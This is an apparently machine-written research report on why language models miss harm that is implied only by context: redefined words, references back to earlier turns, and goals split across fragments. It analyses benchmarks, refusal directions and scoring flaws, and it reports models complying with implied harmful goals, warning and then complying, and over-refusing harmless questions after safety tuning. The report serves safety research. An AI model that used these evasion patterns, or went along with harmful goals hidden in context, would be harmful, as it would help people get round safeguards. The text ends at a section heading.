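# Refusal of requests that are harmful only in context

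## How context can make a harmless message harmful

Developers train large language models, the text-generating programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to decline requests for harmful help. The models usually do so when a user states the harm outright. They are less reliable when the last message in a conversation looks innocent and is harmful only because of something earlier, such as a word the user redefined, an object the user now calls "it", or a purpose the user announced several turns ago. One possible explanation is that the training examples typically state harm in plain words.

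### How models learn to refuse

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The pretrained model can continue text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or decline them. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on examples that pair a user's request with a good reply. Safety tuning is the training after pretraining that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It works in much the same way, using examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. Each example makes the words of the refusal a little more probable after a request of that kind. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

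A typical safety example contains one user message that states the harm and a reply that declines. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split such replies into a stock refusal sentence and a rationale for it. Models they trained on the rationales alone wrongly refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a public collection of about 262,000 safety examples, each pairing a prompt with a reply. It includes 50,050 direct harmful requests in 13 risk categories. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote these requests, and the older GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals. Another 50,050 prompts are harmless but share keywords with harmful ones or touch on sensitive subjects. Their replies comply, so that a model trained on the collection does not learn to refuse every mention of a dangerous word. The remaining prompts, 82,728 harmful and 78,706 harmless,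 are disguised in ways that users try on chatbots.

Developers still use this data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model whose training data is public, lists 49,965 WildJailbreak prompts among the 2,152,112 prompts used for supervised training. Together with two other safety collections, they make up about 5 percent of that mix. But *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found several samples in Olmo 3's data that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests.

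OpenAI has moved away from a strict choice between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the older method as brittle when users hide their intent in harmless-looking or context-dependent requests. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 model answered a technical question but refused a slightly more suspicious phrasing that asked for the same information. The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores to set the reward, so a plainly unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is.

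### A definition and four forms

Write *x* for the last message and *c* for the conversation before it. Let *H*(*x* | *c*) equal 1 if a full answer to *x*, understood in the light of *c*, would help someone do harm, and 0 if it would not. With ∅ for an empty conversation, *x* is a context-dependent request when

*H*(*x* | ∅) = 0 and *H*(*x* | *c*) = 1.

In the ordinary case, called literal harm, anyone can see the harm from the message alone, so *H*(*x* | ∅) = 1. Context can also show that a message that sounds alarming by itself is harmless. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests models on conversations in which a user with an innocent goal explains it after the model refuses.

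The definition attributes harm to the message and context together, so an experimenter can keep the message *x* fixed and change only the context *c*. Two test conversations form a matched pair if they have the same final message but different earlier context, one harmful and one harmless. If a model treats the two differently, the final message cannot be the reason. The definition doesn't require *c* to look innocent. Some tests hide the harm in bland material, while others are easier because they contain strong hints.

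A text adventure can serve as a harmless example. Its rules forbid the game master to help anyone open a certain door, and opening that door represents the harmful act.

A player can give a word a new meaning. For example, she might announce early in the game that "lamp" will mean "door", and later ask how to open the lamp. Without the earlier message, her question would seem to be about changing a bulb.

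A message can also use a pronoun or a description to refer to something mentioned earlier. For example, after a conversation about the door at the end of the hall, the last message might ask what would make it swing open. In *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) built a test around such references. They took 100 harmful prompts from each of 14 categories and had GPT-4 expand each one into a short dialogue whose final question refers back to the dialogue's subject.

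Sometimes a user states a purpose in an earlier turn. For example, the player says that she means to get through the door tonight, talks about other things for a while, and then asks when the caretaker leaves his keys on the desk. The question is clear on its own, but the earlier turn shows what she would use the answer for.

Finally, fragments can combine into a goal. Separate notes in a long document might mention that the player wants to reach the garden, that a single obstacle stands in the way, and that the obstacle has a handle. The last message asks for a plan based on the notes. "Open the door" appears nowhere, so the goal is an inferred objective, one the model must work out from the context. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, write this form as a set of fragments *F* = {*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ}, none of which states the whole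 harmful request *h*, followed by a neutral query *q* that is not equivalent to *h*. To answer *q*, the model has to compute a reconstruction *ĥ* from *F*. The models they tested complied far more often with inferred objectives than with the same requests stated openly.

The forms mix freely in practice: "it" may refer to something that already goes by a false name.

Several better-known ways around a refusal don't depend on context to make a harmless message harmful. A message in cipher has no innocent reading of its own, and once decoded, it is harmful by itself. With nonsense suffixes, the user states the harmful request openly and adds gibberish that a search procedure has found to disrupt the refusal. With persuasion, the meaning is plain throughout, and the model understands the request and refuses it, then gives way as the user keeps pressing. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across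 Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safe responses to such pressure fell from nearly all at the opening turns to roughly 45 percent by the eleventh level of the conversation.

The effects of context and persuasion are not perfectly distinct. In the same experiments, safety did not recover when more of the user's messages became harmless in themselves. The paper suggests that the earlier requests and the model's own partial concessions, which were still in the context, kept influencing the replies. This is an effect of context, but it doesn't change what the last message means.

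### What a correct refusal takes

To refuse the lamp question for the right reason, a model must work out that "lamp" means the door, recognise that the request is harmful because nobody may help open the door, and base its reply on that. Its reply depends on which of these steps fails, if any.

A model that misses the redefinition gives a literal answer, explaining how to unscrew the base and change the bulb. A model that recovers the meaning but fails at a later step produces harmful compliance by explaining how to open the door, perhaps still calling it a lamp. A model that succeeds at every step gives a correct refusal. The other half of the matched pair, in which "lamp" might mean a window that anyone may open, tests for over-refusal, the refusal of a request that is harmless when properly understood. A model that declines this request too may have learned to distrust redefinitions without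 understanding them.

Fu and colleagues distinguished two kinds of harmful compliance in one model's written reasoning. In some cases the model put the fragments together without noticing that the result was harmful, and in others it gave a warning and complied anyway. More training in spotting harm might help with the first kind, but that benefit is less obvious when the model has already written a warning.

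In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured understanding and refusal separately in assistants that receive video from a camera worn by the user. Their benchmark pairs 2,902 harmful requests with short first-person video clips, so the context comes mostly from the video rather than from an earlier conversation. They recorded whether each model refused, and also asked it what the user meant to do, who might be harmed, and how. They counted a request as understood only if the model correctly identified both the action and the harm. The table shows results for three of the nine models, as percentages of all requests.

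| Model | Understood and refused | Refused without understanding | Understood but answered | Neither understood nor refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 35.1 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 7.2 | 6.2 | 24.0 | 62.6 |

Across all nine models, understanding a request roughly doubled the chance of a refusal, from 24.4 to 50.2 percent, but the models still answered about half of the requests they understood. This share probably overstates how often models recognize the danger and ignore it. The researchers tested understanding with separate questions, including one that asked whether the action could cause harm. A model may identify a danger when asked about it without having considered it while writing the original reply.

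### How a misunderstanding can pass for safety

A literal answer about light bulbs does no harm, and many scoring schemes therefore count it as safe. Fu and colleagues have a second model grade each response from 1 to 5 according to how far it carries out the harmful objective. Their safety ratio is the share of responses with a grade below 5:

safety ratio = (number of responses with grade < 5) ÷ (number of test cases).

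This rule counts refusals as safe, along with literal answers, half-answers and nonsense. Attack success rate, the share of harmful test cases in which the model complies, also fails to distinguish refusals from these other responses whenever "did not comply" includes every response that isn't compliance.

In a hypothetical test of 100 context-dependent requests, a weak model refuses 30, misunderstands 45 and complies with 25. A stronger model refuses 45, misunderstands 5 and complies with 50. The weak model has the better safety ratio, 75 percent against 50, although it refuses less often and most of its score comes from misunderstanding. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test for models that take in sound and images, documents real cases in which the judge rated a response "safe" because the model had not understood the request.

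Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice questions until some of them answered safety prompts with single characters. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A scheme that counts only refusals, such as the one in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), groups an irrelevant answer with compliance unless it clearly declines.

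The judge also needs to see the full conversation. A reply that tells the player to turn the lamp's handle twice contains no forbidden word, so a judge that reads only the reply has no reason to object. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) grades responses from −3 to 3 and gives −2 to a response that has no harmful vocabulary but conveys harmful content within the full conversation.

Reporting refusals, literal answers and compliance separately would remove much of the ambiguity. When a study reports only a single number, it helps to check whether models understood the requests. Fu and colleagues cut harmless goals into fragments in the same way as the harmful ones, and found that models could mostly put them back together. Confusion alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results on the harmful versions.

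### Two rules that fit the same examples

According to the literal-coverage explanation, models miss context-dependent harm because their safety training examples state harm literally. Two rules that a model might learn in training, "refuse harmful wording" and "refuse harmful meaning", illustrate the reasoning.

| Request | Refuse harmful wording | Refuse harmful meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request in plain words | refuse | refuse |
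| An ordinary harmless request | answer | answer |
| "Where can I shoot a good photo?" | refuse | answer |
| "How do I open the lamp?", where "lamp" means the forbidden door | answer | refuse |

Training changes a model where its replies differ from the target replies. Both rules give the target reply on the top two rows, so training on such rows alone cannot favour one rule over the other, however many there are. The rules give different replies only on the photo question, which comes from Kim and Kim, and the lamp question.

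WildJailbreak's harmless prompts with alarming keywords belong in the photo row. They count against any rule that reacts to single words, but not against the subtler rule of refusing whenever a message, read correctly and on its own, asks for harm. That rule correctly allows the photo question but still fails on the lamp example. A safety dataset can therefore be large and cover innocent uses of dangerous words carefully, yet contain nothing that teaches a model to look at the earlier conversation.

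This report uses "surface cue" for a word, grammatical form or phrase that often accompanies harm without constituting it. The brevity of a request can act in a similar way. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a recipe for safety tuning in many languages, notes that safety data on its own pairs short task requests almost only with refusals. Training sets for safety filters can have similar gaps. In an audit of responses to harmful prompts, *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found no harmful responses phrased as refusals in the WildGuardMix set and only 114 in another set, where they made up 0.58 percent of refusals.

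Literal examples fit either rule, so experiments are needed to find out which one a model learns. Pretraining has already taught the model to follow pronouns and made-up definitions in ordinary text, so it might extend its refusals to harmful meanings in forms that it never saw in safety training. It might instead learn to refuse based on wording, which is often the easier pattern to learn, and nothing in the data would correct it.

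### Rival explanations and measurements inside the model

There are three other explanations for why a model complies or misses the point. It may fail to understand the request and so miss its harmful meaning. It may understand the request but fail to recognise the harm in it. Or it may recognise the harm without that recognition affecting its decision to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* gives this third explanation, in its title, for failures in languages with little training data.

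Only a failure to understand competes directly with the literal-coverage explanation. Literal training data could leave a model unable to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form, or it could teach the model to base refusal on wording even when it recognises the harm. Evidence about where the process breaks down therefore doesn't by itself show why.

A model that fails to detect the harm may write the same reply as one that detects it and answers anyway, so researchers often cannot distinguish these cases from replies alone. They therefore examine the model's internal computations. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long vector of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from hidden states, such as whether a request is harmful. If a probe succeeds, the hidden states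 contain that information, though the model may not use it.

A direction is a line in the space of hidden states along which some property varies. The usual way to find one is to subtract averages. For a test of how refusal depends on a model's persona, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) took the hidden state at the last token for 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts and computed, at each layer,

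*r* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) ÷ ‖*m*₁ − *m*₀‖,

where *m*₁ is the average over the harmful prompts, *m*₀ the average over the harmless ones, and the division scales the result to length 1. Researchers can then intervene on the direction as well as read it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), whose procedure the persona study followed, reports that removing the direction from the hidden states largely stopped models from refusing, and that adding it made them refuse harmless instructions.

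Later work complicates the idea that refusal has a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with refusals on safety grounds closer to one another than to refusals for lack of ability. Harmfulness and refusal also appear to have separate directions, so a model could represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work from 2025 that found harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and refusal at the tokens just after it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the cosine between the two directions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS as 0.16, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

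These measurements have a weakness that matters especially for context-dependent requests. The 900 prompts behind the formula were all single messages, and the harmful ones came from AdvBench, a standard list of openly harmful requests. A direction computed from them may track harmful meaning or harmful wording, for the same reason that literal training examples may teach either rule. If the direction does not respond to the lamp question, the model may have missed the harm, or the direction may measure only wording.

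## Experiments that state the same goal openly or by implication

If a model refuses because of harmful wording, it should comply more often when the input only implies a harmful goal. There should be no such difference if the model refuses because of harmful meaning and understands both versions. In a paper first posted in February 2026, Fu and colleagues wrote an explicit and an implied version of 100 harmful goals and tested 15 models on them.

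### One goal in four conditions

The goals are openly harmful requests from AdvBench. In the stated condition, the input contains the original request word for word. The other three conditions only imply it. In the combination condition, two pieces of information imply the goal when a model reads them together. The chain condition has three pieces, each depending on the one before. The multi-hop condition has four, and the model must also infer an unstated idea that connects them. In the text adventure, for example, it might have to infer that the obstacle at the end of the hall is a door.

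The last message is always the same neutral question. Even in the stated condition, the harmful request is in the material that the question refers to, and the model has to find it there. The stated and implied versions are both harmful, so they are not a matched pair. Comparing them shows whether a model treats the same harm differently when it has to infer it.

Fu and colleagues ran each condition at three input lengths. At the shortest, labelled 0k, the input held only the relevant material and the question. At 16k and 64k, unrelated text from books surrounded the material and brought the input to about 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. Across the three lengths, each model faced 1,200 test cases. The newest models tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025.

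### Scores for stated and implied goals

The table shows the average safety ratio of the 15 models, in percent. A higher ratio means that fewer responses fully carried out the harmful goal.

| Condition | 0k | 16k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Combination | 60 | 46 | 45 |
| Chain | 54 | 43 | 41 |
| Multi-hop | 52 | 40 | 40 |
| Average of the three implied conditions | 55 | 43 | 42 |

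With no filler text (0k), the gap between stated and implied goals is 44.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 40.4 to 48.4. Fu and colleagues estimated the interval by redrawing the 100 goals at random 10,000 times, keeping all the results for a goal together. The gap is 52.6 points at both 16k and 64k, so most of it exists without filler, and long documents widen it somewhat.

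Models differ a great deal. The next table shows the average of the three implied conditions for seven of them, with the stated condition at 64k for comparison.

| Model | Implied, 0k | Implied, 16k | Implied, 64k | Stated, 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 71 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75 | 74 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 60 | 52 | 100 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 91 | 58 | 40 | 98 |
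| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 44 | 64 | 60 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 19 | 16 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27 | 5 | 6 | 55 |

A model's score on stated goals is a poor predictor of its score on implied ones. At 0k, all 15 models scored at or near 100 percent on stated goals, while their averages on implied goals ranged from 8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91 percent for GPT-oss-120b. Length also affected models differently. GPT-oss-120b lost more than half of its safety ratio between 0k and 64k, but Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher with long inputs than with short ones. Those two may have refused more often, or they may have failed more often to put together a complete answer, which the safety ratio also counts as safe. Gemini 3 Flash was unusual because its score on stated goals fell to 55 percent at 64k, so length weakened its refusals even when it didn't have to infer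 the goal.

Fu and colleagues sorted the goals into seven categories of harm, and the gap appears in all of them. The safety ratio for implied goals, averaged over models and lengths, ranged from 32.6 percent for cybercrime to 62.0 percent for harassment. They also ran three of the models on all 520 AdvBench requests. On these, the safety ratio averaged 80.6, 57.1 and 47.3 percent for implied goals at the three lengths, and at least 97 percent for stated goals.

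On HarmBench, a second collection of requests, the gap was in the same direction as on AdvBench but smaller. On 100 HarmBench requests, GPT-oss-120b scored 97 percent at 0k when the goal was stated and 94 percent on average when it was implied. At 64k, the scores were 91 and 69 percent, a difference of 22 points, compared with 58 points for the same model on AdvBench.

AdvBench dates from 2023 and is widely used, so developers may have trained their models on its exact sentences. The stated condition repeats those sentences word for word, while the implied conditions put the same goals into new text. Some of the difference between the conditions could therefore come from the models' familiarity with the AdvBench sentences.

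### What the harmless control can and cannot separate

Fu and colleagues used harmless goals as a control to test whether safety ratios were low because models failed to follow scattered information. For each harmful goal, they wrote a harmless one from the same field, presented it in the same conditions with the same final question, and measured how often the model's answer recovered the harmless goal.

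On multi-hop goals at the 64k length, GPT-oss-20b recovered 100 percent of the harmless goals and had a safety ratio of 40 percent on the harmful ones. The corresponding figures were 95 and 37 percent for GPT-oss-120b, and 95 and 14 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Recovery of harmless goals was at least 95 percent for all three models across all three implied conditions and all three lengths.

GPT-oss-20b fully carried out 60 of 100 harmful multi-hop goals at 64k. Confusion is a poor explanation for those 60 responses, since misunderstandings usually count as safe, but it could explain some of the other 40. The model's perfect score on harmless goals suggests that confusion explains few of them, though that score doesn't show how many of the 40 were true refusals.

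The comparison also doesn't show what happened in any single harmful case, because the harmless goals are different, and a model that easily assembles the pieces for those might struggle with some of the harmful ones. Even a complete harmful answer doesn't prove that the model worked out what the information was for. The pieces already contain part of the answer, so a model could join them into a procedure without inferring its purpose. The harmless control can't distinguish a model that recognizes a harmful goal and carries it out anyway from one that assembles text competently without recognizing what the result would do.

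There are two reasons for some caution about the control figures. First, all 30 published accuracies are multiples of 5 percent, as they would be with about 20 cases per condition. If the samples were that small, a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate as low as 83 percent, which is still far too high for confusion to explain much. Second, when goals were stated, GPT-oss-20b recovered only 75 percent of the harmless ones at 64k, fewer than when it had to infer them. Its 99 percent safety ratio on stated harmful goals at that length may therefore include some requests that the model never found. This matters much less at 0k, where it recovered 95 percent of stated harmless goals and had a safety ratio of 100 percent on harmful ones.

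### More reasoning and a reminder

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some have a setting for the amount of reasoning. Fu and colleagues varied this setting on GPT-oss-120b. With implied goals at 64k, the safety ratio was 12 percent at low effort, 40 percent at medium and 63 percent at high. At 0k, it was 72 percent at low effort, 91 percent at medium and 92 percent at high. The gains were largest in the conditions that required the most inference. Fu and colleagues suggest that working out the goal and judging it may draw on the same limited amount of reasoning.

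They then counted the two kinds of harmful compliance in the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b at 16k. At low effort, 7 percent of the responses were safe, 72.7 percent missed the harm, and 20.3 percent gave a warning and complied. At high effort, 76 percent were safe, 13.0 percent missed the harm, and 10.0 percent gave a warning and complied. The share of unsafe responses that came with a warning roughly doubled, from 22 to 43 percent. Extra reasoning seems to help a model notice harm more than it helps the model act on what it notices.

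The paper's sample traces suggest how this happens. In one low-effort case, GPT-oss-20b's reasoning only lists what the answer should contain. With medium effort on the same goal, the model mentions its usage policy, concludes that a description is allowed, and answers with a note about responsible use. With high effort, it goes back and forth over whether the policy forbids the answer, then refuses.

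GPT-oss-120b avoided carrying out many more of these harms when it reasoned for longer. Reasoning effort changes neither a model's weights nor its training data, so literal safety training cannot have left the model simply unable to recognise most of them. A narrower form of the literal-coverage explanation is still possible, though it is a conjecture. A model that reasons at length often writes out the implied goal in plain words, and its own text then resembles the literal requests in its safety training. As Fu and colleagues note, the trace analysis is observational, and more effort may also change a model's style or make it more likely to recall its policy.

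A simple instruction had an even larger effect in some models. Fu and colleagues added a system prompt, which a model receives before the user's messages, telling the model to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. Averaged over the implied conditions, the safety ratio rose from 68 to 97 percent for GPT-oss-20b, from 20 to 76 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 78 to 99 percent for GPT-5.2. On 100 harmless but sensitive questions, each asked at three lengths, over-refusal rose from 4.7 to 11.7 percent for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3 to 13.3 percent for GPT-5.2, but fell from 3.3 to 1.7 percent for GPT-4.1.

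GPT-4.1 is the most informative of the three. It has no separate reasoning stage, and it had one of the lowest scores without the instruction. The instruction raised its score by 56 points with no increase in over-refusal, so general caution is a poor explanation for the gain. It seems more likely that GPT-4.1 could judge many of the implied goals but did not do so unless told to.

It is less certain how well such instructions keep working in long inputs. In the multi-hop condition at 64k, the instruction still raised GPT-4.1 from 13 to 67 percent and GPT-oss-20b from 40 to 95. But *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which compares safety instructions with adjustments to a model's hidden states, found that instructions lost their effect against fixed attack prompts as the context grew. In the longest contexts, models resisted attacks less well with the instruction than without one. The two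 studies used different attacks and different models, and either difference may explain the disagreement.

### Two safety-tuned variants

If the problem is too little safety training, more of it should help. Fu and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, with two versions that other researchers had safety-tuned using SafePATH and STAR-1, methods designed for reasoning models. The first two columns show safety ratios, and the last shows over-refusal on XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain alarming words, all as percentages.

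| Model | Stated goals | Implied goals | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.0 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| With SafePATH | 100.0 | 82.3 | 41.2 |
| With STAR-1 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 36.4 |

Both methods eliminated unsafe responses to stated goals, but only reduced them for implied goals. SafePATH left 18 percent of the responses to implied goals unsafe, and STAR-1 left 45 percent. Safety tuning therefore carries over to implied harm to some degree. This counts against the strongest form of the literal-coverage explanation, under which it would not carry over at all.

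The increase in over-refusal makes the gains hard to interpret. A model that refuses two in five innocent questions because they contain words like "kill" or "shoot" is following something close to the rule "refuse harmful wording". Such a model can also refuse more of the implied harmful goals if the pieces contain a few alarming words, as many do. XSTest consists of ordinary single questions, so it can't show whether the tuned models also tend to refuse any input that asks them to combine scattered information. Running the harmless control on SafePATH and STAR-1 would test this. If a tuned model still recovered nearly all the harmless goals and refused the harmful ones, it would have learned something about meaning.

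### What else differs between the conditions

An independent model checked all 300 implied versions. No single piece contained a whole request, and in 295 versions the pieces together implied the original goal. But in 161 versions, or 53.7 percent, at least one piece contained a partial hint of harm. The implied conditions therefore test whether models refuse on incomplete evidence, and only some cases come close to having every part look innocent. If models respond to hints, their safety ratios on material without hints would be lower than the published ones.

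A more serious difference is how much the model has to contribute. When a single sentence states the goal, the model must supply the harmful content from its own knowledge. When the goal is implied, the input already contains much of that content, and the model mostly organises and completes it. A model may be more willing to summarise what a user has given it than to produce the same thing from nothing, whether or not anyone states the goal. The judge was given only the original request and the response, so it could not account for material the user had supplied. A fifth condition that combined the stated request with the pieces would separate the two influences. If models refused in that condition, the open statement of the goal would be what matters, whereas if they complied, the supplied material would explain much of the gap.

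The scoring rule probably has the opposite effect and makes the gap look smaller. A grade of 4, which still counts as safe, means that the response contains clearly prohibited content but does not directly fulfil the request. The medium-effort answer described above, with its note about responsible use, received a 4. Such partial answers are likely to be more common for implied goals, because models tend to refuse stated ones outright. A stricter rule would therefore probably lower the scores for implied goals more. The choice of judge seems to matter little, since three models agreed on 96.3 to 96.8 percent of grades. However, the models could share the same mistakes, and human graders did not check their grades.

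When Fu and colleagues had a different model prepare the implied versions, GPT-oss-20b's scores changed by 3.4 points on average. GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio depended little on where the pieces appeared in a long text, but it averaged 86.1 percent when they were next to each other and 68.0 percent when they were spread throughout the text. For GPT-oss-20b, the averages were 73.8 and 72.3 percent. The three implied conditions differ in several ways, including the number of pieces, so the small decline from combination to multi-hop can't be attributed to reasoning depth alone.

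It is unclear how far the findings extend to other context-dependent requests. When a player announces that "lamp" means "door", the model has to apply only one substitution, and the later question about opening the lamp is specific. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the model must piece together a goal from several places, and the final question is generic. The redefinition takes less inference, which might make it easier to catch, but it also removes the telling word from the question and supplies none of the answer. Fu and colleagues also use single messages with no earlier replies by the model, whereas in the dialogue tests the last message refers back to previous turns.

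### Later tests and newer models

Tests from later in 2026 use other designs, and some avoid difficulties in this one. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) divided harmful instructions across material that tool-using agents retrieved. When the instructions were not adapted to the agent, they succeeded in only 5.1 percent of cases on average across seven models, and in none for GPT-5.6-Luna.

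*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, September 2026) compared 647 harmful requests, each written at three levels of explicitness. Every version is one short message with the same intent, with no filler, no parts to assemble and no supplied content. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 12 of the requests (1.9 percent) when they were blunt, 71 (11.0 percent) when they were direct and 340 (52.6 percent) when they were indirect. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts, which makes all three figures higher than a single attempt would.

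An indirect request might be a milder one, in which case the model would be right to answer it. To check, Karne had two graders compare the answers with the original request. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version, and for 297 of these both graders rated at least one answer harmful. The experiment is also relevant to the worry about familiar sentences in AdvBench. Many of the blunt versions were newly written, and Gemma still refused nearly all of them, so its refusals did not depend on having seen the exact text. None of these requests is context-dependent, because the harm can be recognized from the message alone. The results do show that stating the goal openly has a large effect in at least one recent model, even without the other differences between the conditions of Fu and colleagues.

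Anthropic obtained a very different result with a similar change. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a safety report released with the model, describes 70,000 harmful English prompts that were generated by a model and rewritten to make their intent less explicit. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.18 percent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 98.40 percent, almost the same as its 98.60 percent on the ordinary English prompts. By comparison, the same Sonnet 4.5 averaged 81 percent on implied goals at 0k and 52 percent at 64k.

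The rewriting may explain part of the contrast. In the example Anthropic published, the softened request still contains details that reveal its purpose, all in one message. Some of Sonnet 4.5's refusals may also have come from general caution, since it refused 8.50 percent of harmless prompts that came with long justifications, while Opus 4.6 refused 0.04 percent. Opus 4.6 avoided almost all of this over-refusal without becoming less safe on the harmful prompts. Neither SafePATH nor STAR-1 achieved this on the smaller model.

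The published evidence on more recent Claude models is less direct. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous Claude models did, which is the behaviour needed when the goal has to be inferred. But newer models do not improve steadily on every kind of harmful request. In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

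## Dialogue tests in which the last message depends on earlier turns

Fu and colleagues used single messages, but in a conversation the assistant has already replied to some of the material that makes the last message harmful. Researchers have built tests for this situation since at least 2024. In most of them, the user wants something harmful, but in several recent ones the user is in distress and isn't trying to get around any safeguard.

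### An early test with references to earlier turns

CoSafe, by Yu and colleagues, contains 1,400 dialogues with three user turns each. GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the assistant's earlier replies. Yu and colleagues tested five small open models on both the dialogues and the original single prompts, and a moderation model classified each reply as harmful or harmless. The figures in the table are percentages.

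| Model | Harmful replies, single prompt | Harmful replies, dialogue | Reported "attack success rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 34.7 | 53.5 | 31.6 |
| LLaMA2 | 14.5 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| ChatGLM3 | 7.4 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 16.6 | 15.3 | 13.9 |
| LLaMA3 | 34.9 | 11.0 | 30.5 |

LLaMA2 gave harmful replies far more often in dialogues than in response to single prompts, but LLaMA3 gave them far less often and Mistral slightly less often. Yu and colleagues offer three reasons for the decreases. First, the effect depends on the category of harm. For example, harmful replies became more common for discrimination and less common for sexually explicit content. Second, LLaMA3 refused some of the questions, which also lowered its helpfulness scores. Third, a dialogue contains more information than a single prompt, which can help a model notice the danger.

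The last column shows how often an attack made a model's reply less harmless, not how often the model carried out a harmful request. GPT-4 scored every reply for harmlessness on a scale up to 10, and an attack counted as successful if the score was lower for the dialogue than for the single prompt. The measure doesn't account for cases in which the score rose, so LLaMA3 has a "success rate" of 30.5 percent even though its harmful replies fell by two thirds and its average harmlessness score rose from 6.84 to 7.36.

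Even the large change for LLaMA2 is hard to interpret, because its average helpfulness score fell from 7.76 to 3.64 in the dialogues. If the model had only started complying, that score should have risen, so some of its replies may have been confused as well as harmful.

Yu and colleagues also tried an instruction that bears on the literal-coverage explanation. They told two models to work out what the last question referred to and rewrite it accordingly before answering, which turns a context-dependent request into a literal one. ChatGLM3's harmful rate fell from 13.5 to 9.7 percent, more than halfway to its rate on single prompts. But a plain instruction to be safe lowered the rate to 9.1 percent, and both instructions made the model less helpful, so general caution could explain the improvement just as well as the rewriting.

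### Why matched pairs are a stronger design

CoSafe compares a short prompt with a longer dialogue that ends in a reworded question. The dialogue also includes assistant replies, and the last question occasionally differs in meaning from the original. Yu and colleagues checked 50 dialogues by hand and found 3 in which the question had drifted or become milder. Any of these differences could change the harmful rate.

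Even an innocuous earlier turn can affect a model's behaviour. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight models recommend a professional or a helpline when a user describes a symptom of depression or anxiety. They sent each description in three ways: alone, after a turn in which the user sounded distressed, and after a nearly identical turn in which the user was coping well with the same events. Compared with the description alone, the distressed turn significantly raised the referral rate in two models, significantly lowered it in one, and made no significant difference in five. The coping turn lowered it in six of the eight.

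Most of these changes were small, but they show that testing only one kind of dialogue can mislead. A researcher who used only the distressed version might conclude that context rarely matters. If they used only the neutral version, they might attribute the changes to the extra turn itself, when the models may have reasonably inferred that a person who copes well needs less help. Benson and colleagues compared each version only with the single message, so they did not directly measure the difference between the two contexts.

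A matched pair measures that difference. For a set of pairs with identical final messages,

context effect = (refusal rate after the harmful context) − (refusal rate after the harmless context).

Suppose one model refuses 80 percent of final messages after harmful contexts and 75 percent after harmless ones, while another refuses 60 percent and 5 percent. A test with only harmful contexts would rank the first model higher. But a harmful context raises the first model's refusal rate by only 5 points, compared with 55 for the second, so most of the first model's refusals depend little on what the user meant.

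### The same questions after different openings

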